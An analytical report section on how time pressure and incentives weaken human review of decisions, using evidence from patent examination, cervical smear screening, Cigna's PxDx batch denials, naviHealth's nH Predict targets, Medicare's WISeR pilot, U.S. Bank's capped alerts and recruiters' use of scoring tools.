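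Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these cuts to measure how review time affects decisions. They collected 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onward and decided by July 2012, matched them to staff lists covering about 9,000 examiners, and compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. Comparing examiners with themselves rules out the possibility that those who reach senior grades were always more lenient. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so a promoted examiner doesn't start receiving better inventions.

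The last two columns of the table show how far the grant rate rises above its level at the lowest grade, in percentage points.

| Pay grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate | Rise after allowing for experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
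| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Halving an examiner's time is associated with a rise of 10 to 19 percentage points in the grant rate, which averages 68%. The range is wide because examiners also become more lenient in their first few years regardless of grade, and early promotions come so quickly that this effect is hard to separate from the effect of having less time.

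Time pressure pushes examiners towards granting because the law presumes that an application is valid. An examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to reject an application has to grant it. She also has to give written reasons for a rejection, but almost none for a grant.

Promotion brings other changes besides a shorter time allowance, so Frakes and Wasserman checked whether those changes could explain the jump in grant rates at promotion. Higher pay is an unlikely cause, because examiners also get pay rises within a grade, and their grant rates drift down during that time. By her ninth year at GS-14, an examiner's grant rate is more than five percentage points lower than when she entered the grade. This decline suggests that examiners take years to learn to find good reasons for rejection within the shorter time.

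Lighter supervision is harder to rule out. Examiners gain the power to sign off decisions alone at the last two promotions, and supervisors may informally relax before then. But the decline is in rejections for obviousness, which usually take longer, and this suggests that lack of time is the cause. To show that an invention is obvious, an examiner usually has to piece together several earlier documents rather than find a single one that already describes it. Obviousness accounts for 45% of the grounds for rejection on average, and that share falls by about five points between GS-7 and GS-14. Rejections on other grounds level off but don't fall, as they probably would have if examiners had simply stopped caring.

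Examiners also seem to search less. On average, examiners rather than applicants found 55% of the documents cited in granted patents, and this share falls by two to five percentage points. The measure is crude because it omits rejected applications.

To find out whether the extra patents were worse, Frakes and Wasserman looked at 172,103 US patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Both foreign offices allowed 44% of these inventions. The share was seven points lower for patents granted at GS-14 than for those granted at GS-7. That difference is an average over all the patents an examiner grants, most of which she would have granted anyway. If she grants about 70% of applications at GS-14, and 10 to 19 of those 70 percentage points are extra grants, the extra patents would have to be roughly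 27 to 48 points less likely to succeed abroad to lower the average by seven points. This rough calculation assumes that inventions with foreign applications are typical. It suggests that the extra grants were much weaker than the rest, though it doesn't prove that any particular patent was invalid.

### What more examination time would be worth

Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every examiner the hours of a GS-7 would lower the overall grant rate by about 14 percentage points, or 40,000 to 45,000 patents a year. That figure comes from the larger of their two sets of estimates. The set that allows for experience gives a fall of six to ten points. Doubling every examiner's hours would lower the grant rate by nine to 24 points. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that the two used a figure of 19 points in a talk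 to congressional staff.

Frakes and Wasserman also calculate that the money saved on later lawsuits would more than cover the extra salaries for longer examination. Their calculation, which they call back-of-the-envelope, compares only salaries with legal costs. The legal scholar Mark Lemley had argued in 2001 that longer examination wouldn't pay, because so few patents ever matter enough to end up in court. On a fixed budget, longer examination also means fewer applications decided each year, and Frakes and Wasserman cite an estimate that one more year of waiting could cost the world economy close to $12 billion. They suspect that the office gives too much weight to its backlog because, as in Holmström and Milgrom's argument, the backlog is easier to measure than the quality of a decision, but they don't claim to know whether the present hours are wrong.

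### One hundred slides a day

A cytotechnologist examines cervical cells under a microscope and decides whether any might be cancerous or could become so. US law limits her to 100 slides in no less than eight hours, or 4.8 minutes a slide. The limit came from expert consensus, according to *Cytology Workload Issues*, a presentation by an official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) (Gutierrez, 2016). PathologyOutlines, a reference site, lists lower limits for other countries, with 32 slides a day for the UK, 25 to 50 for Italy, 70 for Australia and 80 for Canada.

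In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans each slide and picks out 22 small areas (fields of view) for the cytotechnologist to examine. She can report the slide as negative if they all look normal, but has to examine the whole slide if anything looks abnormal. A competing system that picks ten fields, FocalPoint GS, followed in 2008.

With so much less to look at, a reader could plausibly handle more slides, and the FDA accepted a limit of 200 a day for ThinPrep. The evidence came from a trial with eight cytotechnologists, none of whom had screened the highest daily totals it reported. The maker calculated the fastest average, 230 slides a day, by scaling one cytotechnologist's output from about four and a half hours of screening a day to eight. The highest daily figure, 320, was one person's best hourly output multiplied by eight, and neither calculation allows for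 tiredness.

Laboratories had been counting machine-assisted slides in different ways, and in 2010 the FDA told them to use one method. A slide counts as half if the reader examines only the chosen fields, as one if the reader examines the whole slide, and as one and a half if the reader does both. The daily total may not exceed 100. If a fifth of slides need a full examination after the chosen fields, the average slide counts as 0.7, so a reader may screen about 143 a day, at 3.4 minutes each. The FDA warned that exceeding the limit "is a public health risk". It also complained that supervisors were not setting the lower individual limits that the law requires, and said that the maximum should never be used as a performance target.

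### What readers missed at higher speeds

Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging System*, asked three cytotechnologists at an Indianapolis laboratory to speed up in stages. The cytotechnologists worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for another three, and then for two weeks towards a personal goal about 15% above that pace. They screened 9,667 slides in total, and their colleagues rescreened every slide.

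| Result | Usual pace | Final two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Slides a day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Slides a day by the FDA's count | 66 | 83 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides examined in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Abnormal slides missed | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The second row is calculated from the other figures. It matters for policy because even at their fastest, these readers were well within the legal limit.

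Readers reported fewer slides with slight, ambiguous changes (4.9%, down from 6.7%), but they found mild precancerous changes, which are easier to recognise, about as often as before. Findings of serious precancerous change fell from 0.9% to 0.7%, which could easily be chance. Among the ambiguous slides they reported, the share with a high-risk virus rose from 48% to 59%, which suggests that readers had begun to report only the more obvious ones.

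The share of abnormal slides that readers missed rose from 11 in 291 to 21 in 300, with a p-value of 0.08. Elsheikh and colleagues tripled the numbers of misses, on the grounds that a second screening finds only about 30% of them, and reported p below 0.01. Tripling the counts adds no observations, so the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks.

The paper's tables also give inconsistent counts for the final phase. The readers' separate results add up to 267 abnormal slides out of 3,107 (8.6%), while the combined table gives 300, which would be 9.7% of the same total. The fall from 10.4% is still unlikely to be due to chance if the lower count is correct (p is about 0.02), but it could easily be if the higher count is.

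The study had only three readers and no comparison group working at the usual pace, so it can't separate the effect of speed from that of tiredness after several weeks of testing. The readers also knew that colleagues would recheck everything, which may have made them less careful. However, Elsheikh (2015) reports similar results from a second study of the same design, with three readers using FocalPoint GS.

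Larger comparisons across laboratories show a similar pattern, though laboratories differ in more than speed. Elsheikh describes a review of studies that compared ThinPrep with manual screening, counting every slide as one. Below 60 slides a day, workload made no difference to accuracy. Between 60 and 103, readers with the machine found more cases of serious precancerous change than those without it, and above 103 that advantage disappeared. *Assessment of manual workload limits in gynecologic cytology*, which compares three large trials, found that automated screening did worse relative to manual screening when the manual readers had at least six minutes a slide and no more than 50 slides a day. Part of the machine's apparent benefit may therefore depend on how rushed the manual readers are.

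In 2011 the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that a laboratory average no more than 70 slides a day by the FDA's count, with at most seven hours of screening. If a fifth of the slides are examined in full, that limit equals 100 actual slides at 4.2 minutes each. The society also wanted readers to examine at least 15% of slides in full, or twice the share with abnormal cells if that was higher. This minimum protects full examination, the step that hurried readers had cut. The cytotechnologists' society, ASCT, agreed in its *Workload Recommendation On Automated Pap Test Screening* (2012) that a limit of 100 by the FDA's count was too high and that 70 might be more appropriate.

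### Changes in smear screening since 2012

FDA officials were still working with the 100-slide limit in 2016, when Gutierrez presented timings of 102 cytotechnologists by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The median full examination took close to the 4.8 minutes that the limit implies, but a limit based on the slower quarter of readers would have to be lower. Gutierrez proposed weighting slides differently for each reader, starting from the median times and updating the weights every few weeks based on that reader's work. If the updates relied on speed alone, a reader who rushed would get lower weights and be allowed to screen more slides. Gutierrez suggested keeping the weights within a set range, which would reduce this problem but not remove it. New York State has its own rule, and its Wadsworth Center (2026) published proposed revisions in August involving limits of 80 and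 100 slides.

Hologic's Genius system, which the FDA cleared in 2024, uses AI to pick out suspicious cells and shows them in an on-screen gallery. In *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues, 2025), readers assessed the same 1,500 cases with Genius and with ThinPrep, at least two weeks apart. The average review took 70 seconds with Genius and 138 with ThinPrep. Of 87 cases that the laboratory had originally reported as abnormal, readers called 74 abnormal with Genius and 66 with ThinPrep, a difference that could be due to chance. They agreed with the original negative reports 92% of the time with Genius and 96% with ThinPrep.

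Readers in this study spent much less time per case, with no measurable loss in detecting abnormal cases. They were faster because the machine had gathered the relevant cells in one place, and nobody had told them to hurry. However, only four of the 87 abnormal cases had clearly serious precancerous changes, too few to show whether readers missed more of those. Two of the eight authors work for Hologic.

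Managers may also be tempted to extrapolate from the speed of the new system. Cytotechnologists using Genius averaged 65 seconds a case, which works out to more than 440 cases in eight hours. The figure of 320 slides a day came from the same kind of extrapolation. Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), the instructions for the device, leaves it to the laboratory's supervisor to set a limit for each person.

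### Auditors who sign off unfinished work

Audit firms budget hours for each part of a client's accounts, and auditors sign each step of the plan when they have completed it. Signing a step without completing it is called premature sign-off. It looks the same on paper as a finished check, so researchers have mostly studied it through anonymous surveys. Since the 1970s, auditors have admitted to the practice in these surveys and have often blamed tight budgets.

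These admissions show that trained professionals who could lose their licences sometimes certify checks they haven't made, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens. Suppose a researcher surveys 200 auditors, 100 reply and 50 admit to premature sign-off. The true share of the 200 could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, depending on the people who didn't reply, and higher still if some who replied falsely denied it. An auditor who did it once ten years ago and one who does it every week may both answer yes. Auditors may also overstate the role of the budget, because blaming it is more comfortable than admitting to boredom. The survey also doesn't show whether any of the unfinished steps would have uncovered an error.

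After the Indianapolis study, the three cytotechnologists said they had worked faster by no longer looking beyond the machine's 22 fields, treating subtle warning signs as normal and avoiding discussions of difficult slides with colleagues. Two had used timers. Although the supervisors had stressed that the goals were not quotas, the cytotechnologists treated them as quotas and said they felt guilty for thinking less about patients. The laboratory's figures support the main points of these self-reports, since full examinations and reports of ambiguous changes both fell.

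### From doing the task to checking a machine

Naito cites the patent results to support the capacity condition and extends them to people who review AI output. The extension is most convincing about which way reviewers will err. Changing an automated award takes more work than approving it, just as rejecting a patent application takes more work than granting it, so reviewers who are short of time should approve too many awards.

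The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. About a third of patent applications fail, whereas errors may occur in only a few per cent of the automated decisions a reviewer sees, so she has fewer mistakes to miss. A patent examiner forms her view of an invention from her own search, but a reviewer may see the machine's answer before she has formed a view, which in the laboratory made hurried people more likely to accept it. The machine has also done part of the reviewer's work, though, so she may need less time to begin with. Examiners lose hours from allowances that start at 20 to 45 hours, so their records don't show what happens when a review is cut from 20 minutes to three.

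Smear screening is a closer match because readers work from what a machine has selected. When they sped up, they kept to the selected fields and cut back on the rest of the slide, which they examined only if they judged it necessary. A hurried reviewer in the benefit office would probably do the same with a screen that highlights certain lines of a payslip, and miss whatever the software hadn't highlighted. The comparison is limited, though, because ThinPrep shows readers where to look but not whether the slide is normal. The Indianapolis results therefore can't show how readily readers would have deferred to a verdict. Testing that would require varying the time per case among people whose job is to review decisions a machine has already made, and rechecking what they approved.

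In both jobs, having less time affected the difficult checks most. Examiners made fewer obviousness rejections but still found inventions that a single document had already described. Cytotechnologists overlooked faint, ambiguous changes but still found the easily recognised ones. If the benefit office tested a shorter review using only easy seeded errors, it might therefore miss a decline in the harder checks.

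## Case reports from health insurance

Health insurers in the United States employ people to approve or change decisions proposed by software, so these employees' work resembles the benefit office's reviews more closely than patent examination or smear screening does. Insurers seldom publish how long the reviews take, and outsiders learn about them mostly from leaked documents, former employees and lawsuits.

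### Cigna's batch denials

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated how Cigna met this requirement. Their article, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, described a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it considers each one necessary. When a bill arrives, software checks whether the list pairs its procedure code with its diagnosis code. If it does, Cigna pays automatically. If it doesn't, the software marks the claim for denial and passes it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

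Former employees told the reporters that medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file. One said it took ten seconds to submit 50. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in January and February 2022, and three of the doctors signed more than 264,000 of the denials.

PxDx made it cheaper for Cigna to deny small claims. Normally a nurse screens a claim and a doctor then reviews it. Former executives said this could cost a few hundred dollars per denial, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay the claim. In 2014, Cigna considered adding to PxDx a nerve test that it had been paying for without review. Its staff estimated that PxDx would deny more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. If each denial had needed a $300 review, Cigna would have lost almost $3 million.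 The saving therefore depended on doctors spending almost no time on each claim, regardless of what targets they had.

### What the 1.2 seconds measures

ProPublica took its average of 1.2 seconds per case from internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked. A later ProPublica article, reprinted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, describes Cigna's productivity dashboards for the same two months. The dashboards gave each type of task a "handle time", which Cigna said was an average. The 1.2 seconds is probably the handle time for PxDx, so it may not mean that anyone timed a doctor reading a claim.

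At 1.2 seconds each, a batch of 50 claims takes a minute. A doctor might spend that minute scanning the list, or study one odd claim and sign the other 49 unread. Both are consistent with the average, but the average does limit how much the doctors could have read. At that rate, all the doctors together spent 100 hours on the 300,000 denials. If a brief look at a patient's file takes two minutes, they could have opened at most 3,000 files, or 1% of the total. If the true average were ten times as long, the maximum would still be only 10%.

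Reviewing every denial for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours. If each doctor did 125 hours of casework a month, as at the benefit office, 100 full-time doctors would have needed two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped to develop PxDx, told ProPublica that manual review was inefficient and would mean hiring many more medical directors.

The doctors also had some reason to work quickly. Cigna sent them monthly scorecards of the cases they had cleared. According to the later article, a Cigna manager said that transaction volume, a dashboard measure similar to a productivity score, was one factor in raises, bonuses and share awards. Cigna replied that medical directors' pay did not depend on denials or handle time. Both statements could be true, since volume is different from denials and handle time, but a doctor whose bonus depends partly on volume still gains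 by spending less time on each case.

### Cigna's defence

Cigna says it built PxDx to pay doctors faster, and that the system does simple code-matching without AI. It says it applies PxDx to about 50 low-cost procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, and pays 94% of the claims automatically. According to Cigna, the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. A doctor whose claim fails can resubmit it with a corrected code or appeal, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for the refused amount. Cigna adds that the savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it runs, and that Medicare also refuses claims with mismatched codes without offering a conversation with a doctor.

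The *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) sets out both sides' positions in the lawsuit *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. Cigna's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but don't offer another. They say that medical directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before agreeing to a denial. They also quote ProPublica's own statement that PxDx let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny.

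This defence is strongest where coverage depends only on the codes. If a plan never covers a chemical peel for a given diagnosis, nothing in the patient's file could change the decision, and a five-minute review would be wasted. But the doctor's signature on the letter also adds nothing in that case, even though it suggests a medical judgement.

The defence is weaker where a patient's history matters. ProPublica describes Nick van Terheyden, a doctor with bone pain whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no previously documented deficiency, which would have been hard to establish without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found it justified. That reviewer knew the test had confirmed a deficiency, so part of the judgement may be hindsight. The case still shows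 that a person who reads the record can reach a different answer from one who looks at the codes, but it doesn't show how often that would happen in 300,000 cases.

### What the court has decided

The plaintiffs allege in their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that Cigna promised that doctors would make decisions but used an algorithm instead. They cite ProPublica for the 1.2-second figure, so the complaint doesn't provide a second measurement. They also dispute that Cigna is only spending other people's money, saying it funds some of the plans itself.

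In March 2025 the judge let part of the case continue. He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because, by Cigna's account, the plaintiffs could not point to anything in their plans that required payment or prohibited a system like PxDx. Two claims survived for some plaintiffs. One is that Cigna breached its duty to act in members' interests under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, and the other is unfair competition under California law. At this stage a judge considers whether the alleged conduct would break the law if it occurred, so the ruling isn't a finding about how the doctors worked.

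In the dispute over who could sue, Cigna (2024) submitted a statement from one of its doctors saying that the claims of two named plaintiffs, including the woman the case is named after, had not gone through PxDx. The judge later dismissed both from the suit. Patients can't reliably tell from a denial letter which process produced it, so letters and complaints are a poor way to count PxDx denials.

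Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed to question Cigna's last corporate witness in mid-October 2026. The plaintiffs would ask the court on 29 October to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. The existing schedule set the trial for the end of November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

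### naviHealth's target for agreeing with the software

The alleged pressure at Cigna was to work fast, whereas the reported target at naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, limited how far staff could depart from the software's estimate. The software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need rehabilitation, for example in a nursing home after a hospital stay. The patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run under Medicare, the US public programme for older people.

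In November 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported, from internal documents and interviews with employees, that managers in 2022 wanted patients' stays to be within 3% of the length nH Predict had estimated. In 2023 managers narrowed the margin to 1%. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

For a predicted stay of 20 days, 3% is about 14 hours and 1% is less than five. If the target applied to each patient, a case manager could not add a single day. If it applied to her average across 50 such patients, a 1% target would allow ten extra days in total, and one patient with a bad infection could use them all. She could then extend a second patient's stay and still meet the target only by sending someone else home earlier than predicted.

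More review time would not solve this problem, because a penalty for departing from the prediction reduces what a reviewer gains by catching an error, and may leave her worse off. A case manager with time to read the whole file could conclude that the patient needs another week and still follow the prediction to protect her job.

The target also makes the tool's accuracy harder to judge. If staff end patients' stays near the predicted day, actual stays will match the predictions even when patients needed longer, and a manager who compared the two would conclude that the tool was highly accurate.

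Insurers can have legitimate reasons to want stays near a forecast. Nursing homes that charge by the day have a reason to keep patients longer than necessary, and an estimate based on similar patients could reveal that. UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions but is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. This is compatible with STAT's account if a doctor formally makes every refusal but case managers, who are held to the target, choose which stays the doctor reviews.

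The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in 2023, and a judge let part of the case continue in February 2025. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, explain that the case depends on plan documents which said that clinicians would make coverage decisions. Either side could therefore lose regardless of how good the software's predictions were.

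In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce at least some of the documents in six of the seven disputed categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial*. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports that these include records of whether the company designed the technology to override doctors' judgement. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. The plaintiffs object in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier.

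### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has required advance approval for few treatments. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private contractors use AI and other software to screen requests for certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. CMS pays them a share of the spending they prevent, and adjusts the payment based on quality, speed, and the experience of patients and providers. When it announced the pilot in June 2025, CMS said that licensed clinicians, not machines, would make the final decision to refuse a request.

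The payment rule gives the contractor a financial interest in refusing treatment. Suppose, using invented figures, that a treatment costs $10,000 and the contractor keeps 15% of the spending it averts. The contractor earns $1,500 if a refusal stands and nothing if the treatment is approved. If a clinician spends half an hour on the file and overturns the software's refusal, the contractor loses the $1,500 as well as her time. In a benefit office, the employer gains nothing when a reviewer catches an error, whereas the contractor loses money.

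Audits could correct this if the penalties were large enough. If CMS rechecked 5% of refusals and took back the fee for each wrong one it found, a contractor that knew a refusal was wrong would still expect to keep $1,425 by letting it stand. Overturning the refusal would pay better only if CMS added a penalty of more than $28,500 for each wrong refusal it found. The adjustments for quality and experience may serve a similar purpose, but rewarding speed could encourage reviewers to sign refusals quickly as well as to approve requests quickly. This calculation leaves out contractors' interest in protecting their reputations and future contracts.

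When only refusals require a clinician, refusing takes more work than approving. Patent examiners face a similar imbalance, and they grant more patents when they are short of time. In WISeR, however, the fee encourages refusals. Which effect is stronger depends on how long the clinicians actually spend on each refusal. If they can sign refusals in batches, the requirement adds almost no work.

Counts of requests, refusals and delays can't show whether the clinicians read the files. A low refusal rate might mean that the clinicians corrected the software's mistakes, or that doctors had stopped requesting doubtful treatments. To tell these apart, CMS would need to publish how many refusals the software proposed, how many the clinicians changed and how long their reviews took. Delays matter more here than at Cigna, because patients waiting for approval haven't yet had the treatment.

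### What a reversed appeal shows

Critics often use successful appeals to estimate how many denials were wrong. In May 2023, before *Kisting-Leung* began, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, chair of a congressional committee, asked Cigna for its PxDx records. According to ProPublica, she noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five denials of advance approval, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. She suggested that PxDx might be producing similar mistakes if the figures were at all representative.

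Members appealed 20% of these denials, and 80% of those appeals succeeded. If a successful appeal means that the denial was wrong, at least 16% of all the denials were wrong. Nobody retested the denials that members didn't appeal, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 16%, if all of those were right, to 96%, if all were wrong.

The range of possible error rates is even wider when few people appeal. The families suing UnitedHealth alleged that nH Predict had an error rate of 90%, because over 90% of appealed denials were reversed. They also said that about 0.2% of patients appeal. These figures show only that between 0.18% and 99.98% of denials were wrong.

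People who appeal are unlikely to be typical of everyone whose claim is denied. People who are very ill, or who owe only a small amount, may not appeal even when they would win. In an invented example, an insurer denies 10,000 claims, 500 patients appeal and 400 of them win. Perhaps 1,000 denials were wrong, and 40% of the patients affected appealed, along with 100 patients whose denials were right. Or perhaps 8,000 were wrong, and 5% of patients appealed whether their denial was right or not. The reversal rate is 80% in both cases, but the error rate is 10% in the first and 80% in the second.

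The 0.2% figure is also doubtful. The plaintiffs in the Cigna case use it too, but their source covers policies bought through government marketplaces, and the plaintiffs had coverage through employers. According to a document ProPublica saw, Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, which is 25 times the 0.2% rate.

A reversal doesn't always mean that the reviewer made a mistake. The patient's doctor may have sent new information, and Cigna says its medical directors would overturn a denial if they received evidence that the treatment was necessary. An insurer may also reverse a denial because disputing it would cost more than paying the bill. But a doctor who resubmits a claim with a corrected code may get paid without an appeal, so that denial never appears in the statistics. Van Terheyden lost one appeal and won the next on the same blood test, so a failed appeal doesn't prove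 that a denial was right.

A random sample avoids most of these problems. If independent doctors reread 200 denials drawn at random and found 20 wrong, the error rate would probably lie between 6% and 14%. Appeals data on hundreds of thousands of denials give a far wider range. At half an hour a file, the review would take 100 hours, as long as Cigna's doctors apparently spent on all 300,000 denials.

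### What the documents can prove

The leaked scorecards are good evidence of Cigna's target in early 2022, how managers measured it and how many cases each person signed, partly because the company made them for its own use. They don't show how other insurers work, although Muney said that he had built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare. Former employees can describe what signing a batch involved, but those who talk to reporters may be the ones most unhappy with it. Their accounts are stronger evidence where the spreadsheets match them, as they do on speed.

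A rise in denials after an insurer adopts new software is weaker evidence about how carefully people review claims. NFP, an insurance broker, cites a US Senate committee report that found AI-based claims software had contributed to a surge in denials of rehabilitation and similar care at the largest insurers. But the software might have caused that surge by finding more claims that failed the rules, even if reviewers read every file carefully.

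Only internal logs could show what happened between the software's output and the doctor's signature. Useful logs would record when the doctor opened the batch, which files she opened, how long each stayed open and which claims she removed before signing. For nH Predict, they would also record each change to the predicted stay and what happened to the employee who made it. If the Cigna logs showed that doctors regularly pulled claims out of a batch and paid them, the 1.2-second average would look much less damning. If almost no claim ever left a batch, investigators would still have to reread a random sample of claims to learn whether the doctors had missed errors or the code list had produced very few.

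## Inspections and records from banks, benefit offices and recruiters

Reporters learned about review at Cigna and naviHealth from insiders, but a regulator or prosecutor can demand an organisation's records and question its staff. One such investigation found that a bank had based the number of suspicious payments it examined on how many staff it employed to examine them.

### A bank that capped its alerts

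US banks must report payments that they suspect involve crime. Software flags unusual payments, and investigators decide which of them justify a suspicious activity report to the government. Payments that the software doesn't flag normally go unexamined, so leaving a payment unflagged is also an automated decision.

In February 2018 the parent company of U.S. Bank, then the country's fifth-largest bank, settled criminal charges over its monitoring for suspicious transactions. It agreed that the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* was true, so the details are firmer than allegations in a lawsuit. The bank's software, SearchSpace, gave each transaction a monthly score for how unusual it was for that customer. A bank would normally investigate everything above a chosen score, so that alerts increase when suspicious activity does. On the vendor's advice, U.S. Bank fixed the number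 of alerts instead. It allowed 1,500 a month in 2004 and 500 by 2009, although the bank had grown. SearchSpace also ran 22 rules for particular warning signs, and the bank capped alerts from the six rules that produced the most.

FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from the US Treasury's financial crime unit, concludes that the bank kept the caps because they let it employ fewer people. The bank had only 25 to 30 investigators for much of the period, and an internal document from as early as 2005 described the limits as "increasingly based on staffing levels". A manager warned in 2009 that suspicious activity reports would be 47% higher than in 2007 and police and other official inquiries 123% higher, while staff had grown by 15.6%. The bank usually said it cut the first cap because the rules found more suspicious activity and investigators should spend their time there,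 which would be reasonable if it had not restricted the rules too. For wire transfers, the bank chose which alerts to investigate. In June 2013, over 57,000 customers (possibly with some duplicates) triggered wire alerts, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

The bank knew roughly what it was missing, because investigators regularly tested a sample of cases that fell just below the cut-off. By October 2009 they had tested 47 and filed reports on 17, or 36% (the bank's memo incorrectly gives 26%). In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests said 30% to 80% of the sampled cases had led to reports over the past year, depending on the rule. FinCEN gives the average as 50%. A consultant later sampled 68 accounts that had fallen below the limits in 2013 and found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them (38%).

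A cap can be reasonable, since under Bartolucci and Vivo's rule a team of fixed size should check the riskiest cases and leave the rest. But if the team is about the right size, the cases just below the cut-off should hardly be worth checking. At U.S. Bank, two or three more checks would typically have produced another report, which is strong evidence that the team was too small. Staff wanted to lower the thresholds but had nobody to review the extra alerts. In April 2012 the bank stopped testing cases below the cut-off. According to the minutes, most of the suspicious customers below it would eventually cross it and be reviewed, but in the small sample behind this claim, fewer than half did.

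After regulators intervened, the bank re-examined several six-month periods and generated 24,179 new alerts. These led to 2,121 late reports covering $719 million, or about one report for every 11 alerts. The rate is much lower than in the tests, which is unsurprising, since the tests sampled only cases close to the cut-off and the re-examination also covered other gaps in monitoring. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the late reports to suppressed alerts. The reports record suspicions, so their total doesn't show how many payments were criminal.

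The Federal Reserve (2018) lists a forfeiture of $528 million to the Justice Department and penalties of $75 million and $185 million from two other authorities. These amounts overlap, and *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, puts the total at $613 million. Some of that was for other failures, including the bank's handling of a customer who ran an illegal lending business. By the time of the settlement, 228 of the bank's staff investigated alerts as part of their duties. Assuming a cost of $100,000 a year each, employing another 200 investigators for five years would have cost $100 million, about a sixth of the penalties. The caps were expensive in hindsight, but a bank that put its chance of being caught below one in six could still have expected them to save money.

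Inspectors were slow to find the caps. The bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, received documents in 2008 and 2010 that gave monthly alert targets. Bank officials didn't disclose that staffing determined the targets, even when examiners asked how the bank managed its alerts. The regulator found clear evidence only in 2014, after it assigned a new examiner who had once worked at the bank. An inspector who checked only how carefully investigators handled their alerts would have missed the problem, because the suppressed cases never reached the investigators.

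### Recruiters who read the high scorers

Reviewers can also leave cases unexamined when the software has no cap. The ICO found this in 2026 among employers that use automated tools to score job applicants for "fit". Most employers believed the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers had to review the scores and select the candidates themselves. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers with many applications concentrated on the high scorers, and either approved the rejection of low scorers without considering them or didn't intervene at all.

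In the ICO's case study, a manager sees each applicant's answers and a red, amber or green score. She has been trained to review every score. She reads the green applications and perhaps some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated even though she clicked the button for each. Two applicants for the same job can therefore go through legally different processes, one with human review and one without.

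Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, the software scores 120 of them green, and the manager has ten hours to review applications. She can give every application 36 seconds or every green one five minutes. If she wants to fill the post, she will probably choose the green ones. If she then turns down 60 of them, her employer can cite those overrides as proof that she isn't deferring to the software. But the overrides don't help the other 880 applicants, whose scores might have been wrong.

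The findings are weaker evidence of how common the practice is, because the ICO describes a pattern without counting the rejections that nobody read. It cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely. The evidence also doesn't show that the low scorers deserved a better result. Employers seldom learn how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, so they rarely receive a complaint or correction after a mistaken rejection.

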